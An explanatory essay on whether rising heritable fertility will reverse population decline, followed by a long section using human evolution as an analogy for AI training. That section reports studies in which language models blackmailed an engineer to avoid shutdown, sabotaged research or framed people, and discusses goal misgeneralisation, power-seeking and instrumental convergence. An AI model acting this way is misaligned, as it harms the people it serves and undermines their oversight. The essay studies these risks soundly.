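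These correlations could come from genes or upbringing. Twins help to separate the two, because identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation, within one population, that genetic differences account for. If family sizes correlated at 0.30 among identical twins and 0.15 among fraternal twins, the simplest method would be to double the difference, which gives an estimated heritability of 0.30. This method assumes that identical twins do not have more similar families for other reasons, such as being closer to each other and copying each other's decisions.

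*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews estimates of how heritable fertility is. In populations that have been through the demographic transition, the estimates mostly range from 0.2 to 0.4. The estimate for Danish twins born in the 1950s was slightly more than 0.25, and the median in an American study was 0.33. Upbringing shared by siblings generally mattered less than genes.

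The heritability of fertility was much lower before the transition. Among Danish women it rose from close to zero to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 while fertility was falling. Long-standing selection for more births would have removed much of the genetic variation in fertility. Once couples could choose how many children to have, genes that influenced their wishes or their use of contraception could start to affect family size. A heritability estimate from one period therefore may not hold in the next.

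Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA by checking whether unrelated people who are more genetically alike have more similar family sizes. Tropf and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, found that common genetic variants accounted for about 10% of the variation in women's number of children and 15% in their age at first birth. The method misses rare variants, so it should give lower figures than twin studies. Later work by Tropf's group suggests that the genes influencing these traits also differ between countries.

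### Projections with inherited fertility

The United Nations' projections assume that fertility in a country that has finished its transition will fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how fast a trait will change:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential here is the gap between the average child's family size and the average woman's number of children. In the example of families with one or three children, the gap is 0.5, so with a heritability of 0.3, average fertility would rise by 0.15 children per woman in a generation.

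Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, as they would if births occurred at random and at the same rate for everyone. The average child's parents then have exactly one more child than the average adult, whatever that average is. With a heritability of 0.3 and generations of thirty years, fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, or about 0.01 a year. That is enough to change the projections considerably by the end of the century.

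| Median projection | UN method | With inherited fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population, 2100 | 660 million | 800 million |

In this model, world population has less than a 5% chance of levelling off this century.

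The rate of increase depends on how much family sizes vary. Among white Americans in the NLSY79 survey, two-child families were much more common than the random pattern predicts. If such clustering halved the variance, fertility would rise half as fast. The equation also has no upper limit, so fertility would keep rising at the same pace even after it reached three or six children.

A more serious problem is that the model includes no new influences that lower fertility. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, point out that the model implies constantly rising fertility after the transition, whereas fertility in developed countries has fallen over the past half-century. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection in *How Long Will Population Fall?*. Collins and Page assume that, without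 heritability, world fertility would soon settle near replacement, but other researchers think it could fall far below that level.

In December 2012, Collins and Richards proposed in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad increase to above replacement level. Fertility in most of these countries then fell. In Sweden it dropped by 0.54 children per woman between 2010 and 2023, while selection at the speed Collins and Page assume would have added about 0.13. Selection could therefore have been acting at that speed throughout without being noticeable in the birth rate.

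Collins and Page acknowledge that cultural or environmental changes could delay a recovery in fertility, but argue that such changes will become less able to keep it low. The people whose share of the population is growing had large families despite reliable contraception, low child mortality and jobs for women, so it would take a different kind of change to discourage them.

### A growing minority

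Suppose a distinct high-fertility group forms 1% of a population and doubles each generation, while everyone else only replaces themselves. If all its children stay, it becomes the majority in seven generations, or roughly two centuries. Now suppose 30% of its children leave and adopt the majority's fertility.

| Generation | Group's share if nobody leaves | Group's share if 30% leave |
|---|---|---|
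| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 7% | 3% |
| 5 | 24% | 5% |
| 7 | 56% | 9% |
| 10 | 91% | 17% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 38% |

If 30% leave, the group grows by 40% per generation instead of 100%, and its share of the population eventually levels off at 40%. At that point, leavers add enough people to the majority that both parts grow at the same rate. Average fertility settles at 40% above replacement, so the population keeps growing even though the group never becomes the majority.

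If the majority is instead shrinking, with about 1.5 children per woman as in much of Europe, the total population falls to about a quarter of its original size over six generations before it starts to grow. Selection could therefore eventually reverse population decline without preventing a very large drop first.

Arenberg and colleagues give the condition for long-run growth. If nobody joins the group from outside, the share of children who stay, multiplied by the group's fertility relative to replacement, must exceed one. In the example above, 0.7 × 2 is 1.4, so the group grows. It would shrink if more than half of its children left.

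They also describe a population in which some people do join the high-fertility group. Women in the group have 1.2 daughters on average, and other women have 0.33. Of the daughters born into the group, 80% stay, and 25% of those born outside it join. About three-quarters of the population end up in the high-fertility group, yet the population shrinks by about 1% per generation. A researcher who found that daughters resembled their mothers and that one group had above-replacement fertility might wrongly conclude that the population would grow.

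### The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox

The Amish easily meet the condition for growth. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimates that the Amish population grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 401,000 in 2024, and that at least 85% of Amish children join the church. The population doubles in a little over twenty years, less than a generation, so it is growing faster than the invented group would even if nobody left that group. But the Amish make up only about 0.1% of Americans. If they kept growing at this rate and the rest of the population stayed the same size, they would need about two centuries to match it.

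Ultra-Orthodox Jews live by a strict interpretation of religious law. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, ultra-Orthodox women in Israel had about 6.4 children each in the early 2020s, compared with about 2.5 for other Jewish women. The group is already more than an eighth of Israel's population, so it could change the country's average fertility within a few decades.

Neither group is certain to keep its high fertility. Ultra-Orthodox women had more than seven children on average in the early 2000s. The Hutterites, once the most fertile population on record, had much smaller families by the end of the twentieth century. As the Amish population grows, more of them will have to live without farms, which could lead to longer schooling and closer contact with outsiders.

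Arenberg and colleagues show that such declines are common in larger populations. They examined 48 mostly developing countries that account for about 60% of the world's births, and found that the number of children women had by age 30 had fallen across generations in all but two. It had also fallen in each of 16 groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women still have more children than others, but completed fertility fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

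This is good evidence against expecting religious people in general to restore high fertility. It is weaker evidence about small, strict communities, which barely affect the average for all religious Americans. Members leaving could even strengthen these communities over time. If the people who leave are those who like communal life least, and that preference is partly heritable, a larger share of each later generation may stay.

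### New reasons to have small families

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled how inherited preferences compete with new ways of life. As Colleran explains, children in the model take their preferences from their parents but can adopt a way of life only if they have seen someone live it. At the start, 80% of people would prefer a life with few children, but everyone has a large family because they have never seen an alternative.

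When a small-family way of life appears, the 80% of people already inclined towards it adopt it quickly, and average fertility falls. The other 20% keep having large families. Their children mostly share their preferences, so people who want large families make up a larger share of each generation until fertility recovers.

In a second version, there are many possible ways of life, and children's preferences differ from their parents' more often. Someone who resisted the first small-family way of life may like the next. Low fertility can then last as long as new ways of life keep appearing quickly.

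Whether selection raises fertility depends partly on how fast ways of life change. Suppose 20% of couples have three children and the rest have 1.5, for an average of 1.8. Suppose also that children inherit their parents' preference and marry people who share it. Because large families have twice as many children, couples who have three make up 33% of the next generation, then 50%, then 67%, when the average reaches 2.5. But if, in every generation, half of the couples who would have had three children adopt a new way of life and have 1.5 instead, the large-family share drops to 17% and then 14%, and the average stays below 1.8.

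Long education, careers for women and intensive parenting could each count as a new way of life in this sense. Collins and Page suggest that virtual reality might become attractive enough to be another. The model cannot predict how often new ways of life will appear, but it shows that low fertility can persist even when preferences are inherited, and that the outcome depends on whether culture can keep changing faster than selection responds.

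### What would selection favour?

Now that contraception is reliable, a stronger wish for children is the most obvious trait for natural selection to favor. An American study cited by Collins and Page put the heritability of people's fertility desires, ideals and expectations between 0.24 and 0.76. The wide range shows that researchers can measure these traits only poorly.

Selection also favours earlier births. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, used records of people born between 1925 and 1977. Mothers who had their first child earlier had more children overall, and the relationship was about twice as strong among women with only primary education as among university graduates. But social change moved age at first birth in the opposite direction to selection, raising the average among graduates from 24.4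 for women born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977.

Genetic data show current selection more directly. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) calculated 33 such scores for about 410,000 British people of European descent in UK Biobank, a large health study. They compared the scores with how many children people had relative to others born in the same year. After weighting the sample to resemble the wider population, they found that 23 of the scores were clearly related to number of children. Scores that predicted more education, higher earnings and better health generally went with fewer children, in both the participants' generation and their parents'.

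The effects are small. Over about thirty years of births, several average scores changed by around 5% of a standard deviation, and emigration or differences in who volunteered could explain part of that. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong et al., 2017) reports that in Iceland the average education score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade among people born between 1910 and 1990. At that rate, it would take about a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. Actual schooling rose greatly over the same period.

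These results also do not mean that selection is acting against intelligence or ambition, because the scores pick up differences in family background too, and a variant can predict schooling for many reasons. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found the strongest effects among people with low incomes and little education, and the direction reversed among women who had their first child at 22 or later. They suggest that higher earning potential lowers fertility mainly among poorer people and single parents, for whom the earnings given up to look after children outweigh the effect of a higher income. The participants were all born before 1970, so the relationship may already have changed.

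These data are compatible with selection for a weaker interest in status, but they do not measure it, since someone can earn little and still care intensely about status. Selection may also act in different directions in men and women. In Estonia, women with only primary education had the most children throughout the period, but among men born since the 1950s, university graduates generally had the most. A genetic variant that led to more schooling would tend to leave women with fewer children and men with more, so the two effects would partly cancel out.

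Religious commitment may matter more than any of these traits, and people can pass it on without passing on genes for it. *Fertility in Advanced Societies*, a review of research, cites a study by Rijken and Liefbroer in which children's own religiosity fully accounted for the link between parents' and children's childbearing. If people acquire religious commitment mainly through upbringing, high fertility could spread faster than it would through genes, but it could also disappear within a generation if children stopped believing.

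### Larger families without a link to wealth

Average fertility and the wealth–fertility gradient can change independently. Swedish men already have low fertility overall, but wealthier men have more children. If strict religious communities led a recovery, fertility could become high while wealthier people had fewer children than poorer people.

Suppose the group in the example reaches its 40% share, its women have 4.2 children each while other women have 2.1, and its members earn half as much as everyone else. Average fertility would be about 2.9, but poorer people would have more children than richer people. The earnings assumption is realistic because the Amish end formal schooling early and many ultra-Orthodox men in Israel study religious texts instead of doing paid work.

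Genetic selection would not necessarily restore the link between wealth and number of children either. It favours whatever leads to more children under current conditions, and in Britain the genetic variants associated with having more children were also associated with lower earnings. A stronger wish for children could spread equally among rich and poor, so that the rich still had no more children than the poor. People might also keep pursuing wealth just as hard, since selection would weaken that drive only if it continued to reduce the number of children they had and if differences in the drive were partly genetic.

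Wealth could again affect how many children people have if most people came to want large families. Lottery wins in Sweden have only a small effect on births, which suggests that most couples now stop at two for reasons other than money. But couples who wanted six would need larger homes and more childcare, and many would run out of money before having six.

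## What does the human case suggest about the goals of AI systems?

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet most people today want money, status and about two children. AI training also favours some results over others, so it might likewise favour one aim and produce a system that pursues another. Some AI researchers treat the human case as a warning. Others think evolution and training differ too much for the comparison to be informative.

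Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a way to score the network, such as how well it predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that improves the score. Developers therefore decide what counts as a high score, but not how the network achieves it.

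### How the analogy developed

In an early essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, imagined beings that care only about their genetic fitness. They would eat because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful. Evolution did not produce such beings, partly because it is hard to build a mind that reasons well enough to do without appetites. Economists explain inherited tastes similarly.

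*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea into a technical framework. It distinguishes what a designer or training process optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A designer optimises a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap does not search for anything. A neural network, however, might search through possible plans for those that best meet some objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and the training algorithm that produced it the base optimiser. The mesa-optimiser's objective can differ from the base optimiser's.

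Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example of a base optimiser, one that produced human brains. Brains plan and invent, but few people care how common their genes become, and a decision not to have children can be very bad for fitness. In a footnote, the researchers call the comparison only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist. They do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

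They also give an invented example of how the mismatch could arise in a machine. Suppose an agent is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It would earn the same reward whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. If it later enters a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may go to the doors or the furniture, and no one could predict which from its training record.

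In 2022, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the stronger claim that an AI system's abilities should carry over to new situations better than good aims do (quoted in Byrnes, 2025, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*). They argued that training can correct a false belief because the belief leads to failed predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects an aim that matches the intended one in every training case and differs elsewhere. Humans, for example, went from stone tools to Moon landings without coming to care about genetic fitness, and they invented condoms. Soares used the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI system's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to follow.

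Yudkowsky and Soares brought the analogy to a wider public in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they use the analogy to argue against the intuition that developers who keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way will end up with friendly AIs.

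Writers have come to use the analogy between human evolution and AI training to support a much larger conclusion. Hubinger and colleagues needed only one case in which an optimising process produced an optimiser with different aims, and humans are such a case. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will normally produce badly mismatched aims in very capable systems. A single case cannot establish that unless evolution closely resembles AI training, and most of the dispute is about whether it does.

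### The coin at the end of the level

An early experiment produced something like the red-door problem in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall.

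Di Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents could still run, jump and avoid enemies, but they often missed the coin and went to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues an aim other than the intended one.

Running to the wall and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor agents that pursued the coin. Suppose the coin had been somewhere else in one level out of ten. An agent that always ran right and missed it in those levels would have averaged 9 points, and one that looked for the coin could have averaged 10. Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different proportions of the levels, and the failure became rarer as that proportion rose.

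*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with coins at the right-hand end kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, and it came to pursue the coin even though it received no reward information in those levels.

For many of our ancestors, gaining resources went with having descendants, but the link was much looser than the one between the wall and the coin in CoinRun. Reaching the wall always went with reaching the coin during training, whereas a man's status was a poor predictor of how many children he had. Selection therefore acted on many people whose wealth did not match their number of descendants, and people still did not evolve to pursue descendants directly. Lack of variety explains the CoinRun failure,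 but it is at best part of the explanation for the human case.

The experiment also shows only the agents' behavior. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system appears to pursue from one it represents internally and uses to choose its actions. An agent that has only learned to press "right" whenever the path is clear would fail in the same way as one that plans a route to the wall.

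### How trained values carry over

Language models learn from far more varied material than one video game, and developers try to teach them values as well as skills. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

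*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour in Anthropic's own models mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools such as email. Good behaviour in conversation had not carried over to situations in which the model could act.

The researchers then gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, various kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

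| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethics and values | About 3% |
| More dilemmas of this kind (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation achieved little, while examples that also gave good reasons achieved much more. The advice data was a twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of dilemmas but worked as well, although in these conversations a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The quality of the advice data mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's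 statement of how Claude should behave and why, the rate was 19%.

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. Training directly on the dilemmas did not improve results on such tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations.

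In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although this material was not designed to reduce blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least when that training was meant to make the model harmless.

These results partly support the warning from evolution. Training on the right behaviour can produce a system that behaves well only in familiar situations, and developers who test it in those same situations may not notice. But they also show that how far values carry over depends heavily on the training material. Developers can train a model on explanations of why an action is wrong, or on thousands of stories, while natural selection could do nothing similar.

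Success on these tests does not show what goals the models have. A model that cares about people could get the same score as one that has learned to recognise ethical dilemmas and respond with approved reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

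### Was the modern world a new test or a new training run?

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes the most thorough objection to the analogy. Pope argues that evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and the sensations that people find rewarding, and that each person then learned what to do and what to value during a lifetime. In this view, training a network by gradient descent is more like that lifetime of learning than like evolution.

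The CoinRun experiments tested agents that had finished training. Pope argues that modern people differ from those agents because today's office workers did not first grow up as foragers. Foragers and office workers began with similar brains but learned from different experiences, so Pope treats them as separate training runs, whose behaviour unsurprisingly differs because their data did.

Pope explains the sudden growth of human abilities in a similar way. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, while evolution takes a single step. Most animals lose nearly all of this learning when they die. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it through culture, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers can't make a similar gain by preserving learning that would otherwise be lost, because they already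 put most of their computing power into training one large model. Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast, for example if AI systems do AI research, but sees no reason to expect it to resemble human evolution.

Pope argues that developers would repeat what happened in evolution only if they built a learner whose rewards did not depend on human values, gave it billions of times more learning than the outer process, and let it run without supervision, which no sensible developer would do.

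Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that Pope goes too far in concluding that evolution is irrelevant to forecasts about AI. He says that if we discarded every historical comparison whose mechanism we understood and could not apply directly, we would have almost none left. This is a fair reply to the claim that evolution provides no evidence, but it does not show that the evidence is strong.

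Pope's account also changes which kind of failure the human case illustrates. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes two ways a system can end up with unintended goals. The reward may fail to capture what the designers meant, or the system may generalise wrongly from a correct reward. If each person learns afresh under inherited rewards, low fertility is mostly an example of unsuitable rewards. Sweet food and high rank feel rewarding, but these feelings led to descendants only under certain conditions. A child who grows up today among sweet shops and competitive schools learns exactly what the rewards reinforce. This explanation fits the economists' models of inherited tastes.

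The human case suggests that a reward that works well in one environment can teach an AI system something unintended in another. This is a problem, but developers know which rewards they have chosen and can change them.

Byrnes accepts Pope's main point and tries to support the warning with a better comparison. He imagines a designer, Ev, who makes humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with rewards such as pleasure in sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in Africa, where it works, and then leaves. When she returns today, she finds people taking hormonal contraceptives, using drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. The results surprise her even though she chose the rewards and the learning rules, as AI developers do.

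The surprise came largely from changes that people made to their own world. Ev could not test how people would respond to ice cream before anyone had invented it. Byrnes expects the same difficulty with AI systems that keep making discoveries that give them new options. The story depends on Ev being away for 100,000 years, though. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a large difference. His main doubt is whether people can keep it up as AI systems work more independently.

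Pope and Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, expect good aims to carry over further than abilities. In Byrnes's summary, they argue that knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to achieve it. Someone who does not know how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one, so a system that learns human preferences can apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes replies that this assumes the system is reliably motivated by those preferences, which is the point in dispute. Kutasov and colleagues' results fit both positions, since training on advice about everyday dilemmas carried over to very different situations, but training on correct actions alone mostly did not.

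### Are eight billion people a failure?

Another objection is that humans are a poor example of failure. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that humans are an enormous success if measured by how many copies of their genes exist. There are more than 10,000 times as many humans as one would expect for a typical great ape species. Cannell adds that if intelligence tended to make a species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species, and there are none.

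Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*, takes a broader view, in which selection favours anything that lasts or copies itself, whether or not it has genes. People do not have as many children as they could, but humanity might survive for a very long time and spread to other planets. Grace finds it striking that urges which evolved for life 200,000 years ago could lead to that outcome.

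Several readers replied to Cannell and Grace that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, not large populations. One reader, TekhneMakre, described a gene whose carriers have slightly more offspring than non-carriers, but which lowers everyone's fertility as it spreads. Selection would spread the gene through the whole species even if the species then died out. Cannell answered that humans have not failed by any reasonable measure, and that the exact measure does not affect the argument.

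Whether humans are a reproductive success depends on the measure. Humanity has done very well if success means a large population, but most people in rich countries do badly if it means leaving about as many descendants as they could. Relative fitness cannot show whether the species as a whole has succeeded, because some people's shares of all descendants can rise only if others' fall.

The size of the human population is also weak evidence that people share an aim with the process that produced them. One reader pointed out to Grace that survival helps with nearly any goal, so we would expect intelligent beings to try to survive no matter what they valued. An AI system could be just as good at surviving and spreading while doing nothing its developers wanted.

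In summarising Cannell's and Grace's case, Byrnes adds that people still have some children and most still want to. This is a better argument because it concerns what people care about, and it fits the surveys of ideal family size.

In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks have to pay donors, although a man who wanted to spread his genes should be willing to pay them. They add that most tyrants did not try to have thousands of children. They also expect that most parents would eventually let doctors replace all the DNA in their child's cells with different machinery that prevented disease and lengthened life, even though the child would no longer carry their genes. In their view, this shows that parents care about children and not about genes.

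The human case has been used to argue that an AI system might come to care about something close to human welfare, as people care about something close to genetic fitness. With enough technology, the system could satisfy that concern without involving actual people, much as contraception lets people have sex without reproducing.

The examples of sperm banks and replaced DNA are convincing evidence that people care little about spreading their genes, but they do not show that caring about something similar to the intended aim always ends badly. Parents do not love their children as a means of spreading their genes, and in the societies where births have fallen most, they spend heavily on each child. If an AI system cared about people as reliably as most parents care about their children, people might do well even if the system's aim was not quite what its developers intended. In the analogy,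 however, human welfare corresponds to genetic fitness, which parents mostly ignore, not to the children they love. The human case includes both a strong attachment and an ignored aim, and it does not show which training would produce in an AI system.

Evolution also has no one whose intentions could settle what counts as success. Byrnes notes that we cannot say whether Ev, who stands for evolution, would be pleased or horrified by people without DNA, because she is a fictional character. AI developers, however, can look at an unexpected result and say whether it is what they intended.

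### Breeders and inspectors

Some critics think selective breeding is a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that breeders control both an animal's environment and the traits they select for. Developers likewise choose the training text, the tasks and the rewards. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

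Gradient descent also gives developers more control than a breeder has, because it adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples, while a breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear. And a language model can describe in detail what its developers want from it, though a dog's genes contain no description of what people want from a dog.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that natural selection and gradient descent are very different, and in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025) they explain why this does not reassure them. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so selection had to find compact solutions. Looking trustworthy helped our ancestors, and caring about honesty was a simple way to look trustworthy. A neural network can store far more patterns, so it could learn to sound honest in many different conversations without caring about honesty. It could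 understand friendliness without being friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk.

*Selective breeding* concedes that a system may understand its developers' intentions and not act on them, but it argues that training can link understanding to action. Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Among models trained on documents about the constitution, those that remembered its contents better tended to resort to blackmail less often. More training might have improved recall and behaviour separately, so the correlation does not show that knowing the principles caused the better behaviour.

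Developers can also examine a system before releasing it, watch it in use and retrain it when something goes wrong. Selection still acts on people too, but over generations and without foresight. Frequent correction is probably the most important practical difference between the two cases, provided that developers can detect the problem. If they retrain a model until it passes a set of tests, they select for passing those tests, which does not ensure that the model has good aims. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on dilemmas like those in the test, the test stopped detecting misbehaviour that still occurred elsewhere. They therefore prefer to keep some tests unlike anything in the training material.

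Even a good record of obedience leaves some doubt about how a much more capable system would behave. *Selective breeding* gives the example of dogs with superhuman intelligence that still love their owners. Such dogs might replace humans with beings that play with them more.

### Would a system without ancestors want power?

The pursuit of wealth also bears on the narrower question of whether AI systems will try to gain resources and power. The human case seems to support two opposite predictions.

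According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun hold that people seek dominance because ancestors who did so left more descendants. AI systems have no such ancestors, so on this view, expecting them to seek power mistakes a peculiarity of evolved animals for a feature of intelligence.

This prediction depends on three debatable premises: that the human drive comes from natural selection, that AI systems do not go through a similar process, and that nothing else gives them the same tendency.

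If people want money mainly because it helps them get other things, the desire does not depend on their ancestry, and a machine with goals could have the same reason to want resources.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will not escape natural selection. As Boudry and Friederich explain, natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some do better than others, and that later generations inherit the features that helped. AI systems in a competitive market meet these conditions, since companies make many of them, customers prefer some to others, and developers copy what works. Hendrycks concludes that selection will favour selfish systems that are good at surviving and spreading.

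Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimum conditions for natural selection but argue that it is more like domestication. Developers choose variations with some idea of their effects, borrow features from unrelated systems and sometimes start again from scratch. Even under fierce competition, the market selects for obedience if customers keep paying for assistants that follow instructions and cancel those that don't. Hendrycks's conclusion would follow if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without human control, because the systems that best avoided deletion would then become the most common. Boudry and Friederich agree that this would be very dangerous.

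AI systems could also acquire a human tendency without sharing human ancestry, because they learn from human writing. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 models treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in such stories usually do. If so, AI systems can learn a tendency toward self-preservation from science fiction.

### When a means becomes an end

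The opposite prediction is that AI systems may come to pursue resources for their own sake, as some people seem to do. If gaining money, computing power or influence helped a system succeed at many of its tasks, training could leave it with a lasting desire for them, much as selection may have left people with a desire for wealth and rank.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines how a system could mistake a means for an end while trying to learn what a person wants. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may prefer ice cream but want to be healthy. Common methods for learning goals from people's choices do not separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. Means and ends usually go together, but the paper constructs a simple case in which a system that treats a means as an end produces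 very bad results.

An AI assistant can mistake a means for a person's goal. Suppose someone saves $500 a month for five years to pay for a $30,000 operation. An assistant that observes these choices has 60 examples of the person preferring a larger balance. If it infers that the balance itself is the goal, it will help the person save for five years and then try to stop them from spending the money on the operation.

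This prediction also rests on three premises that may be false: that training rewards gaining resources, or something that usually goes with it; that the system learns this as a standing aim, instead of working out in each case whether resources would help; and that later training doesn't remove the aim. People have too few children to learn by trial and error what increases reproductive success, but an AI system can practise a task millions of times, so it may need built-in desires less. If developers include enough tasks in which extra resources are useless or taking them loses points, training should discourage taking them for no purpose, as placing coins at random discouraged running to the wall.

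Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes language models more prone to behaviour such as self-preservation, resource acquisition, deception or resistance to oversight. They measured how often this behaviour appeared in saved versions of the language model OLMo-3 from successive stages of training on problems with checkable answers. The rate was 25.0% before reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% around step 200 and fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a 32-billion-parameter version, it fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

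This is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking. It is weaker evidence about training that rewards acquiring things, such as running a simulated business for profit, because a system can usually solve a problem with a checkable answer without acquiring anything. Because the rise was temporary, a researcher who had stopped at step 200 would have reached the opposite conclusion.

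### Why instrumental convergence needs neither history

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and power. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* traces it to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess can both do more with extra computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off.

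The argument requires a system that has goals, plans how to achieve them and recognises that more resources would help. The system's goals must not rule out taking those resources, and taking them must be worth the effort and risk. The system doesn't need an inherited drive for resources, and training doesn't need to have made them an end in themselves, because the system can work out that they would help.

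A system that seeks resources only as a means should stop when they no longer help, so the explanations predict different behaviour.

| Why a system would seek resources | What this requires | If resources no longer helped |
|---|---|---|
| Selection favoured systems that did | Systems that vary, compete and pass on their features with little human control | It could continue |
| A means became an end | Training that rewarded gaining resources and left a lasting aim | It would continue |
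| Resources help with its other goals | Goals, planning and a worthwhile opportunity | It would stop |

If a system acquired more computing power after completing its task, and was not preparing for a later one, an inherited or learned drive would explain this better than instrumental convergence.

The thesis is also less useful for prediction than it may appear. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a precise version of it but finds that, in many situations, an agent's options cannot be clearly ranked by power. For example, $1 million and a seat on a city council would each let an agent do things that the other would not, so aiming for more power does not settle which to choose. Even when one option clearly gives more power, the agent may have other reasons to reject it.

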